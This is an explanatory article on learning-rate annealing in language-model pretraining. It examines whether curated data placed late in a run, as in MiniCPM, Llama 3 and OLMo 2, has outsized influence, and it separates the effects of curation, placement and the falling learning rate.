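# How much training data counts when it is placed in the final learning-rate annealing phase

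## How a pretraining run ends, and what it means for data to have influence

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these mainly during pretraining, a long training run on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Near the end of the run, they usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to zero or close to it. This last part of the run is called the annealing phase.

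Many developers save small curated sets of mathematics, code or textbooks for the annealing phase, because tokens placed there seem to have a disproportionately large effect on the finished model. Some researchers have since placed documents about how an AI system should behave late in training, hoping to shape a model's dispositions (its tendencies to choose one kind of action over another) at low cost. In most of these cases, the data, their position and the learning rate all change at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

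### Training steps and the learning rate

Next-token training consists of many small corrections. The training program passes a batch of text, often several million tokens, through the model and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the batch. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an algorithm called the optimizer moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, one optimizer step is

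θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient on batch t, and η for the learning rate. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, also rescales the gradient and shrinks the weights slightly at every step, but the learning rate still largely determines the size of the move.

A batch is only a sample of the data, so its gradient is partly accidental. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, split it into a signal, the average direction of improvement, and noise. A lower learning rate shrinks both. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain why developers nonetheless lower it, using a standard bound for a bowl-shaped loss and a constant rate:

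E[L(θₜ) − L(θ\*)] ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² + ησ²

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ\* the best possible weights, μ a measure of curvature and σ² a limit on the noise. The term to the left of the plus sign is what remains of the initial distance to θ\*, which shrinks faster at a high learning rate. The term to the right is a noise floor that rises with the rate and that further training does not remove. The distance term matters most early in a run and the noise term later, so it helps to start with a high rate and finish with a low one. A language model's loss is not bowl-shaped, so Bergsma and colleagues use the bound as a guide to what to test.

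### Schedules

A schedule sets the learning rate for every step. Nearly all schedules begin with a short warmup, in which the rate rises to its peak, and they differ in how the rate then falls.

For years the usual choice was cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave from the peak η₀ to a fraction α of it over T steps:

η(t) = η₀ [(1 + α)/2 + ((1 − α)/2) cos(πt/T)]

GPT-3 and Llama 2 used a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to one tenth of its peak. The developer has to choose the length of the decay in advance. Because the rate falls over the whole run, the annealing phase has no sharp beginning.

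Linear decay to zero is simpler. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 610 million parameters (weights) on 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss was 0.77% lower when the learning rate decayed linearly to zero than when it decayed linearly to a tenth of its peak. Decay to zero with 80 tokens per parameter also gave a lower loss than decay to a tenth with 200, and used 60% less computation. On very short runs of 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero did worse.

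In the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and drops only near the end. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in this form in *MiniCPM*, partly because it lets a developer keep a run going indefinitely and branch off a finished model at any point by lowering the rate. In their tests on a model of 36 million parameters, the loss fell slowly while the rate was high and then steeply once decay began. Decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough to get the full benefit, but 2.5% was too short. These tests concerned only the schedule, so the steep fall can be explained without a change of data.

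It is less clear how much the choice of schedule itself matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared cosine, linear and WSD schedules on a 100-million-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, and all three ended at essentially the same loss. Bergsma and colleagues found linear decay to zero about 0.84% better than the best WSD run at 610 million parameters. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, question the final drop itself. They found that models of one and eight billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never been lowered.

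### Where the practice came from

*Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) credits MiniCPM with the first open description of saving high-quality data for the learning-rate decay. MiniCPM is a pair of small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. Hu and colleagues, who developed the models, saw the loss fall steeply during decay and guessed that this was the time to add high-quality data, including the question-and-answer material that developers normally keep for fine-tuning.

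To test the guess, they ran the decay twice from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, once on ordinary pretraining data and once with the good data mixed in. They then gave both branches the same fine-tuning on four billion tokens. Adding the good data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 44.6 to 50.9, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 42.3. The branch with good data had seen more fine-tuning material in total, but a test on the 1.2-billion-parameter model partly addresses this objection. Doubling that model's fine-tuning from six to twelve billion tokens left MMLU at 47.9, while putting good data in the decay raised it to 49.6. However, the good data lowered the smaller model's GSM8K score from 34.2 to 31.8.

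Hu and colleagues also held that concentrating the good data at the end is better than spreading them evenly, because spreading a small set over a run of open-ended length would repeat it many times. They did not test this belief, since they trained no model with the same data spread over the run. The belief spread anyway, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) lists better data in the decay phase as a key characteristic of the WSD schedule itself.

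### Midtraining and its neighbours

Developers now often call this part of the run midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, curated data mix, often while the learning rate falls. The term doesn't always mean the same thing. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the developers of phi-3.5 used it for a phase for multilingual data and long documents, while those of OLMo 2 associated it with annealing and changes in the data mix.

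Pretraining and midtraining produce the base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a base model whose pretraining has ended, usually after raising the learning rate again. Often a different organisation does it to specialise a model that someone else released. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, calls the border with midtraining somewhat blurry, since the training itself is nearly the same. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use "midtraining" when some general text stays in the mix and "continued pretraining" when training switches entirely to specialised text. Replay means mixing ordinary pretraining data into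 a later stage so that the model does not lose what it learned. Glorioso and colleagues used 60% replay and 40% new data in the annealing phase of Zamba, a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Three claims about influence

The statement that late data have outsized influence can mean three things, and each needs a different comparison run.

| Claim | Comparison run | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|
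| Curation: late curated tokens do more than average tokens | Ordinary data in place of the curated set, from the same checkpoint | Number of tokens, learning-rate schedule |
| Placement: curated tokens do more late than the same tokens spread over the run | The same curated tokens, spread evenly or put in another part of the run | Curated tokens, total tokens, learning-rate schedule |
| Rate: late curated tokens do more because the learning rate is falling | Late and spread placement, each under a falling and a constant rate | Curated tokens, total tokens |

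The MiniCPM branches and the experiments of Liu and colleagues both test the curation claim. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters and compared each curated mix with the same number of further tokens from C4, their ordinary web text. A mix with 20% code lowered the one-billion-parameter model's loss on Python code, measured after fine-tuning, from 2.174 to 1.888. A result like this shows that training on code helps with code, but not whether the code helped more because of when in the run it was used.

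Testing whether placement matters requires keeping the curated tokens fixed and varying only when the model sees them. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a series of models that each received the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best tenth was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. This curve shows the finished model's loss on each batch it was trained on, and under some learning-rate schedules its lowest point comes well before the end of the run.

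The rate claim takes four runs because a falling rate lowers the loss whatever the data are. Two runs with late data, one at a falling and one at a constant rate, would show only this general benefit. What counts is the advantage of late over spread placement, and whether it is larger when the rate falls:

L(spread, falling) − L(late, falling) > L(spread, constant) − L(late, constant)

where L is the final loss. There is a reason to expect the reverse. In the update rule the learning rate multiplies the gradient, so it acts as a weight on each batch, and the batches at the end of a decay get the smallest weight. Luo and colleagues compared data sorted from worst to best with the same data in random order, and found that sorting helped clearly under a constant rate and much less under a decaying one. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports an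 outright reversal for a fixed budget of mathematics tokens: with a constant rate a pure block at the end was best, and with a rate that fell throughout the final stage it was better to start earlier and mix.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, offer an account of why late placement can help at all. In their simplified model the final excess loss is roughly

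T⁻ˢ + η ∫₀ᵀ K(T − τ) σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

The left-hand term falls as training time T increases and signal accumulates, at a rate set by the exponent s. The integral adds up the noise from every moment τ, where σ² is the noisiness of the data and b is the batch size. The factor K is largest near the end, because little training remains to remove that noise from the weights. Clean data therefore help most at the end. But a larger batch averages out noise much as a lower learning rate does, and if the batch size already grows towards the end in proportion to √K, every placement of the clean data is equally good. Placing clean data late is thus partly a substitute for using a larger batch or lower learning rate at the end. Quality in this model means only the absence of noise, so the model does not cover curated data that contain something new, such as mathematics that the web text lacks.

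### What usually changes together

When developers add data late in training, five factors tend to change at once: the data's recency, its share of the mix, its quality, its resemblance to the test, and the learning rate.

Recency means that little or no training follows to overwrite what the data did, and it applies under a constant learning rate too. Share is easy to overlook because ten billion curated tokens are only 1% of a trillion-token run. If they all fall in the last twenty billion tokens, however, they make up half of that stretch, so most steps there pull the model in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues varied start and share on small models. A mix of 80% code gave the best result when it began early, but did substantially worse than a 10% mix when it began 105 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion. They suggest that models lose plasticity as they train. Their runs followed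 a cosine schedule, though, so a later start also meant a lower learning rate.

When the data and the learning rate change together, it is easy to credit only one of them for the result. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports on a small model for European languages. Over the last 10% of pretraining, its developers lowered the learning rate to zero and raised the share of high-quality data to 30%. The loss dropped sharply, and the report attributes this to the data, but Hu and colleagues saw a similar drop from the schedule alone.

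Li and colleagues varied both factors, running cosine and WSD schedules with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with curated data had the best average score, while cosine with curated data scored slightly below plain cosine. They conjecture that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule was too low for the model to adapt to the new mix. If so, the WSD run benefited more from the learning rate it still had when the curated data arrived than from the decay itself. The runs with extra curated data also saw more of it in total, so the comparison doesn't settle whether placing it at the end mattered.

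It is hard to tell from benchmark scores whether data helped because of its quality or because it resembles the test. Li and colleagues ran two decays from the same checkpoint, differing only in whether the data included 7% instruction data (texts in the form of a request and a response). With the instruction data, MMLU rose from 43.75 to 51.21 and GSM8K from 12.81 to 28.89, while HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. They present the gains as inflation of benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues found that better-filtered web text hardly changed the loss on any of four fine-tuning tasks, while a simple count of the tokens shared by a mix and the target task predicted much of the gain. In their models, at least, resemblance to the task explains more than general quality does.

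### Late training that first raises the rate

Many late interventions are not annealing in the strict sense, because the learning rate rises before it falls. Zamba is an example, although Glorioso and colleagues call its final phase annealing. The main phase ended at a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. They then warmed the rate up from zero to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and decayed it exponentially to 10⁻⁷, which they found worked better than continuing from the low rate. The model therefore trained on some of the new data at a higher rate than on the last of the ordinary web text. MiniCPM's decay, by contrast, started from a checkpoint that was still at its peak rate.

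Anyone who continues training a finished base model faces the same choice, because its learning rate has usually already decayed and new data would barely change the weights without a new warmup. Data added this way are recent and often make up a large share of the mix. Their effect is evidence about the annealing phase only if a comparison run repeats the same rise and fall of the learning rate with other data, or uses the same data in the original decay.

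## Llama 3: small mathematics and code sets at the end of the run

Meta added mathematics data late in the training of models far larger than MiniCPM, and found a large gain for one model and almost none for another. It released the Llama 3 family in 2024 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annealing on small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics data can raise scores on key benchmarks, though it quantifies only the gains in mathematics.

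### The GSM8K and MATH test

In an experiment, the Llama Team added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, to the annealing data. On held-out problems, the 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and by 6.4% on MATH, while the improvements on the 405B model were negligible. For the released models, the team kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data so that the benchmarks would still measure performance on tasks the models had not trained on.

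The team does not give the number of tokens in the test or the learning rate at its start, so outsiders cannot calculate the influence per token (the change in the finished model divided by the number of tokens that caused it). It is also unclear whether the 24.0% gain is in percentage points and what baseline it is measured against. If the baseline was the same model before annealing, part of the gain may have come from the falling learning rate. If it was a second anneal on ordinary data, the added problems account for the gain, and the test supports the curation claim. In either case, the test does not show whether placing the problems at the end matters, because no model saw the same problems earlier in its run.

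### Annealing as a test of a dataset's value

The Llama Team also used annealing to judge whether a small specialised dataset was worth having. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes taking an 8B model halfway through pretraining and reducing its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the default mix.

The test therefore uses 12 billion tokens of new data. That is 0.08% of Llama 3's pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, or 0.16% of the tokens the half-trained model had already processed. The new data make up almost one in three tokens during the test, about 375 times their share if they were spread evenly over a full run (one in 1,250). The whole test uses about 0.27% as many tokens as a full 8B run. The team found it more efficient than scaling-law experiments, which would require training a series of small models for every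 candidate dataset. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs similar small annealing tests for its OLMo models.

The test is a sound way to rank datasets. All candidates start from the same checkpoint and follow the same schedule with the same 70% of ordinary data, so a clear difference in the results must come from the candidates. To find out whether a dataset helps at all, the team would also need to anneal on the default mix alone, and it does not mention doing so. Because the new data always come at the end, the test cannot show whether they would have helped more earlier in training.

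The learning rate is another limitation of the test. The 8B model's peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴. If it followed a cosine schedule like the 405B model's, the rate at the halfway point was still about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The 405B model's cosine ended at 8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 190 times lower. The test therefore measures how new data affect a model whose weights can still change a lot, and a dataset that looks valuable there could have much less effect in the last steps of a finished run.

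Because the share is fixed at 30%, the model would have to train on a dataset of only one billion tokens twelve times to fill it, so the result would partly reflect how useful the data remain when repeated. A real annealing phase also has to divide limited space among several curated sets, and testing one set at a time cannot show whether two of them teach the same thing. Finally, the GSM8K and MATH experiment suggests that a result from an 8B model may not hold for a model fifty times larger.

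### How the 405B run ended

The Llama Team pretrained the 405B model in three stages. In the first, the learning rate rose to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps, then fell on a cosine schedule to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1.2 million steps, while the batch size grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens. In the second, about 800 billion tokens of training on long texts extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

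According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the final annealing stage lasted 40 million tokens. The learning rate fell linearly to zero while the team increased the share of very high-quality sources. The team doesn't state the starting rate, but the end of the earlier cosine schedule suggests about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The final model is an average of the weights of checkpoints from this stage. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the weights, much as a lower learning rate does. It also dilutes the effect of the last batches, because the earlier checkpoints were saved before the model trained on them.

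Forty million tokens is only two or three optimizer steps at 16 million tokens per batch, or about 300 sequences of the full 128,000-token length. Nobody seems to have disputed the figure in print. The newsletter dblalock (2024) repeated it without comment in an August summary of the Llama 3 work.

The reported figure of 40 million tokens for the final anneal fits poorly with the rest of the recipe. An anneal that short would last only two or three steps, which leaves little reason to average checkpoints, and the team's own dataset tests ran for 40 billion tokens, a thousand times longer. The figure reported for the first doubling of the batch size, in the initial stage, is also suspiciously small. It is 252 million tokens, only 63 steps into a warmup of 8,000. The team may have written "million" for "billion" in one or both places, but this is a guess.

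### Why the largest model did not gain

The Llama Team explains the null result by suggesting that the 405B model is so good at reasoning and in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt) that it does not need training examples from the same domain.

Meta's explanation is easy to believe for GSM8K, because the large model was close to the maximum score. After post-training, it scored 96.8, against 84.5 for the 8B model. On MATH, it still missed more than a quarter of the problems after post-training, so it must have had room to improve before then. The explanation works for MATH only if the training examples mainly teach something the large model could already do, such as laying out a solution in the expected way.

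Bergsma, Dey and Hestness offer a different explanation in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They assume that the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over 40 million tokens, which is about three steps at a rate near zero. AdamW's final weights are effectively a weighted average of the updates from the whole run, and these last updates get almost no weight. The model would then have retained very little of the mathematics data, and the null result would not be evidence of what large models need.

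To see how much this depends on the 40 million figure, one can sum the learning rate over all steps of a phase, a crude measure of how far the phase can move the weights. The supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3's largest models is a useful comparison because it was meant to change their behaviour.

| Phase | Steps | Learning rate | Sum over the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing over 40 million tokens | 2.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ falling to 0 | 0.000001 |
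| Annealing, if it lasted 40 billion tokens | 2,500 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ falling to 0 | 0.001 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8,500 to 9,000 | 10⁻⁵ | up to 0.09 |

If the published length of the final phase is right, the phase can hardly have changed the model. If it instead lasted 40 billion tokens, it could have moved the weights about a ninetieth as far as the fine-tuning did, which is small but not negligible.

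The AdamW weights lead to a similar conclusion. Near the end of a run, a batch's weight is roughly its learning rate times the weight-decay setting. With a setting of 0.1, which the Llama Team used in its scaling experiments, the final 40 billion tokens would make up 0.26% of the run but get only about 0.01% of the total weight. Each would count for about one twenty-fifth of an average token, and the ratio would be the same for a phase of 40 million tokens. This ratio probably understates the effect of late data, because later training has not made the updates from that data stale. So if the phase was longer than three steps, the argument based on its length fails, but the argument based on the low learning rate still holds, though less strongly.

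A more serious problem is that Bergsma, Dey and Hestness apply the final annealing's schedule to the GSM8K and MATH test, although the Llama Team doesn't state that the test used the same schedule. The test and the final annealing were certainly separate runs, because the released model's annealing data left out the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

The 8B result also makes it doubtful that the schedules matched. The team used similar recipes for its smaller models. If the 8B model's learning rate also fell to a hundredth of its peak, it ended at 3 × 10⁻⁶, less than four times the 405B model's final rate. Three steps at that rate would be very unlikely to produce a 24% gain. So the 8B test probably ran for longer or at a higher rate, and the 405B test may have too. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness acknowledge that they did not retrain the models to check their predictions about earlier recipes.

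Some evidence suggests that annealing can change large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) compares a 72-billion-parameter model before and after a 14.2-billion-token annealing phase at the end of a 1.1-trillion-token run. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on six other benchmarks each moved by less than one point, some up and some down. However, the model had seen only about 15 tokens per parameter, against 39 for the 405B model, so Meta's explanation could still hold for a large model trained on more tokens per parameter. There was also no comparison run on ordinary data, so the falling learning rate may account for part of the gain.

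Neither explanation of the null result is established. Meta could test them by running its 40-billion-token annealing procedure on a half-trained 405B model, with the GSM8K and MATH problems in the mix. The learning rate would then be high enough for these problems to affect the model. If the scores were still no higher than after annealing on ordinary data, Meta's explanation would be much more convincing.

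### Mathematical skill or practice for the test

The 8B model's gain may overstate its improvement at mathematics, because training on a benchmark's training set can also teach a model how to take the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that "training on the test task", meaning any use of knowledge about an evaluation when training a model, distorts comparisons between models. They consider such training acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on leaked test questions.

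Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023. Around that time, technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data for three passes, using 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of worked mathematics for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

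They also tried to reproduce the lead by training only the older models for one pass on the same task data. This raised MMLU by 8.6 points and GSM8K by 22.3 points on average. The GSM8K gain is close to the 24.0% that Llama 3 8B gained from annealing, if Meta's figure is in points. So a short fine-tuning run on relevant problems can produce a gain of this size without any special property of the annealing phase.

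Multiple-choice tests give the clearest evidence that models learn a format. Evaluators usually score ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this cloze evaluation and found that newer and older models did equally well under it. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to cloze evaluation reduced their lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

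This could explain why MMLU improved in *Covenant-72B* while ARC and HellaSwag barely changed. Its developers describe the change as an improvement on more complex tasks and a slight decline on simpler ones, but practice with multiple-choice questions would produce the same pattern if they used the usual scoring methods. Li and colleagues found a similar result when they added instruction data during learning-rate decay, which raised MMLU and lowered HellaSwag. Running a cloze version of MMLU before and after annealing would help distinguish the two explanations.

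The objection is weaker for mathematics. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so models have no such format to get used to, and the 200 million tokens of fine-tuning data contain about 600,000 examples, which can teach how to solve problems as well as how to lay out answers. The experiments show that older models catch up after the same fine-tuning, but not that what they learn is superficial.

The objection also applies only indirectly to the released Llama 3 models. Their annealing data contained no benchmark training sets, but the team chose its pretraining mix partly by benchmark results, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count as implicit training on the test task. The 40-billion-token dataset test has the same weakness if it is judged by benchmark scores, because it then favours datasets that resemble the benchmarks. Comparisons of early and late placement are less affected because both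 models train on the same tokens, though one sees them closer to the end of its run.

The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also give some indirect support to Meta's explanation of the null result. The older models began to do better than chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining without task data, and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ after training on 64,000 task examples. More pretraining can apparently substitute in part for task examples, so the 405B model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, might gain little from them. However, the 8B model was trained with roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, also far above both thresholds, and it still gained a great deal on GSM8K.

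A gain from late task data may disappear before release if post-training covers the same kind of task. The newer models' lead disappeared once every model had the same fine-tuning. In MiniCPM, however, the branch with good data stayed ahead after identical fine-tuning. A base model's higher score is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change until the comparison model has had the same post-training.

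## OLMo 2 and OLMo 3: a curated mix for the last few per cent of training

Ai2 releases the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, so outsiders can check what late data did to them and try the same data on their own models. Meta, by contrast, kept its data private and left out most of the settings behind its annealing tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation of OLMo, whose 7B model went from 24.1 to 67.5 on GSM8K during a short midtraining stage. As precedents for changing the data late, it cites Llama 3, Databricks' DBRX, Ai2's own previous release, and a 2024 paper by Blakeney and colleagues on giving chosen domains more weight at the end of training.

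### The OLMo 2 recipe

OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used a mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web, and the larger models repeated part of it. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule towards a tenth of its peak. For the 7B model, Ai2 stopped the schedule about four-fifths of the way through, when the rate was roughly a fifth of the peak. In midtraining, the rate fell linearly to zero while the model trained on a different mix, Dolmino Mix 1124.

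About half of Dolmino is web text that passed two automatic quality filters. In the 50-billion-token version, another 17% is FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. Academic papers, Wikipedia, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange together make up 15%.

The remaining 21% is mathematics, most of it synthetic and much of it aimed directly at GSM8K. The largest source, TinyGSM-MIND, holds 6.5 billion tokens of invented school word problems, with solutions that a language model rewrote from Python code into ordinary language. Smaller sources include the GSM8K training problems and copies of them with the numbers changed. Walsh and colleagues looked at only 200 of the 1,319 test problems while choosing data, and kept the rest for the final evaluation.

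Ai2 midtrained the 7B model three times from the same checkpoint, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, it averaged the weights from three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The 1B model had a single run of 50 billion tokens.

### Share of the tokens and share of the gain

GSM8K is convenient for comparing midtraining's share of the training tokens with its share of the final score, because a model that has learned nothing scores close to zero.

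| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, all runs | Midtraining's share of tokens | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Part of final score gained in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2% | 3.3 | 43.8 | 92% |
| 7B | 3.9 trillion | 150 billion | 3.7% | 24.1 | 67.5 | 64% |
| 13B | 5 trillion | 600 billion | 10.7% | 37.3 | 75.1 | 50% |
| 32B | 6.06 trillion | 600 billion | 9.0% | 56.2 | 78.8 | 29% |

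The token shares in the table are, if anything, too high, because the runs were parallel and no copy of the 7B model trained on more than 50 billion tokens of Dolmino, or 1.3% of its total. Averaging the copies added little, according to scores for the separate runs later published in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The 7B model's mean score on three mathematics tests was 12.7 before midtraining, between 40.4 and 41.4 after each single run, and 41.7 after averaging.

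Longer runs did not help much either. The 32B model's 300-billion-token run scored 51.9 on the same average, and its three 100-billion-token runs scored between 51.5 and 51.9. The long run contained nearly twice as many mathematics tokens as each shorter run, counting repeats, so the influence per token had fallen steeply.

GSM8K is an extreme case. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25, the 7B model rose from 59.8 to 63.7, so midtraining supplied about a tenth of its final margin over guessing. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.9. GSM8K and DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, account for almost two-thirds of that rise, and the other eight tests gained 4.5 points on average. But scores also rose on tests that Ai2 had not used during development, such as TriviaQA (74.6 to 78.0).

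Before midtraining, the 1B model scored at about chance on MMLU and ARC. Afterwards it scored 44.3 on MMLU and 51.3 on ARC, while its HellaSwag score rose only from 67.5 to 69.5. Much of this pattern could be explained by practice at picking a lettered option, an effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

### What the falling learning rate did without new data

These before-and-after scores combine the effect of Dolmino with that of the learning-rate decay. Walsh and colleagues also ran the comparison that Meta did not report, annealing the 7B checkpoint for 50 billion tokens on different mixes, one of which was more of the pretraining data. The scores below are for a set of multiple-choice tests, a set of tests with written answers, MMLU, and the 200 GSM8K problems set aside for development.

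| Data in the 50-billion-token anneal | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before annealing) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference texts | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web and reference texts, with instruction data | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
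| Filtered web and reference texts, with mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web and reference texts, with both | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

On the multiple-choice tests, ordinary data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the fullest mix gained, and on MMLU it produced 2.0 of 3.3. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from lowering the learning rate, with perhaps a small contribution from the extra tokens, rather than from curated data. On tests with written answers, ordinary data produced less than a fifth of the gain, and on GSM8K it produced none. The claim that curation helps is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for general knowledge.

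Better web text alone did little to raise the score on the GSM8K sample, but mathematics or instruction data did raise it. The sample has only 200 problems, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the order of the last three mixes is uncertain. But the score jumped from 28.5 to 46.0 with instruction data and no dedicated mathematics source, which suggests that the model already had some of the ability and had to learn how to answer.

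Ai2's learning-rate sweep gives another reason to distrust before-and-after scores. Walsh and colleagues tested whether a higher learning rate during pretraining would make annealing more effective. They trained 7B models at peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴ for 300 billion tokens, then lowered the rate to zero over 50 billion more. Training at a fifth rate, 30 × 10⁻⁴, was unstable from the start.

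A higher peak learning rate left the loss higher before annealing, but the loss then fell further during annealing, by almost exactly the same amount. All four models finished at nearly the same training loss, though the loss was slightly higher for the model with the lowest rate. They scored between 62.5 and 64.1 on a set of multiple-choice tests. When the team lengthened the decay to 100 billion tokens for the three higher rates, those models scored between 64.2 and 64.6.

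This fits the noise floor in the bound that Bergsma and colleagues use. A checkpoint taken at a high learning rate looks worse than it is, so the recovery appears to come from whatever data come next. The size of the improvement during annealing is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned in that phase, unless a second run starts from the same checkpoint for comparison.

The sweep also included two models annealed on 100 billion high-quality tokens, after two trillion tokens of training at peak learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. They finished at 73.8 and 73.9. The model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, which might mean that a higher rate helps a model learn the new mathematics. Walsh and colleagues call for more study before anyone relies on this, which is reasonable because it comes from one pair of runs.

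### Microanneals

Ai2 tested candidate sources with what it calls microanneals, because testing each one in a 50-billion-token run would have taken a lot of compute. Microanneals resemble Meta's 40-billion-token dataset test but are much shorter. Each one starts with a 7B model at the end of pretraining and trains it once on a mixture of the candidate source and roughly the same amount of general web text, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The 19 microanneals for OLMo 2's mathematics data used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three runs behind the final 7B model.

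One of them used about 200 million tokens of mathematics, consisting of synthetic problems, arithmetic drills and the GSM8K training set, in a run of 576 million tokens. The score on the GSM8K sample rose from 28.5 to 63.5, although the mathematics equalled only about 0.005% of the data the model had already trained on. Models trained on the full 50-billion-token mixes that Ai2 compared later mostly scored between 60 and 75 on the same problems.

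The falling learning rate cannot explain this, because annealing on 50 billion ordinary tokens left the score at 27.0. The mathematics did not need a high share of the mix either. When Walsh and colleagues spread the same mathematics over 1.72 billion tokens, so that it made up about a tenth of the data instead of a third, the score was 61.0, or five fewer problems correct out of 200. Both shares are still far above what the same tokens would have had in a four-trillion-token run, and both runs came at the very end of training, so comparing them does not test the effect of recency.

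The form of the data mattered a great deal. When Ai2 used the TinyGSM problems with their original Python solutions, the score fell to 25.0. With the same kind of problems but solutions that a language model had rewritten in prose, the score rose to 65.5, and showing them twice raised it to 70.0. Repeating the small mathematics set was also harmless, with scores of 66.0 for two copies and 65.0 for four. Based on these results, Ai2 included TinyGSM-MIND and decided to repeat the mathematics in the longer mixes.

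One weakness of the microanneals is that Ai2 compared them with the checkpoint before annealing, not with an anneal on web text. This hardly matters for GSM8K, which the ordinary mix did not improve, but it does matter for MMLU. The best TinyGSM-MIND run raised MMLU from 59.8 to 62.1, and the ordinary mix alone had reached 61.8, though with four times as many tokens.

### OLMo 3 and the testing of whole mixes

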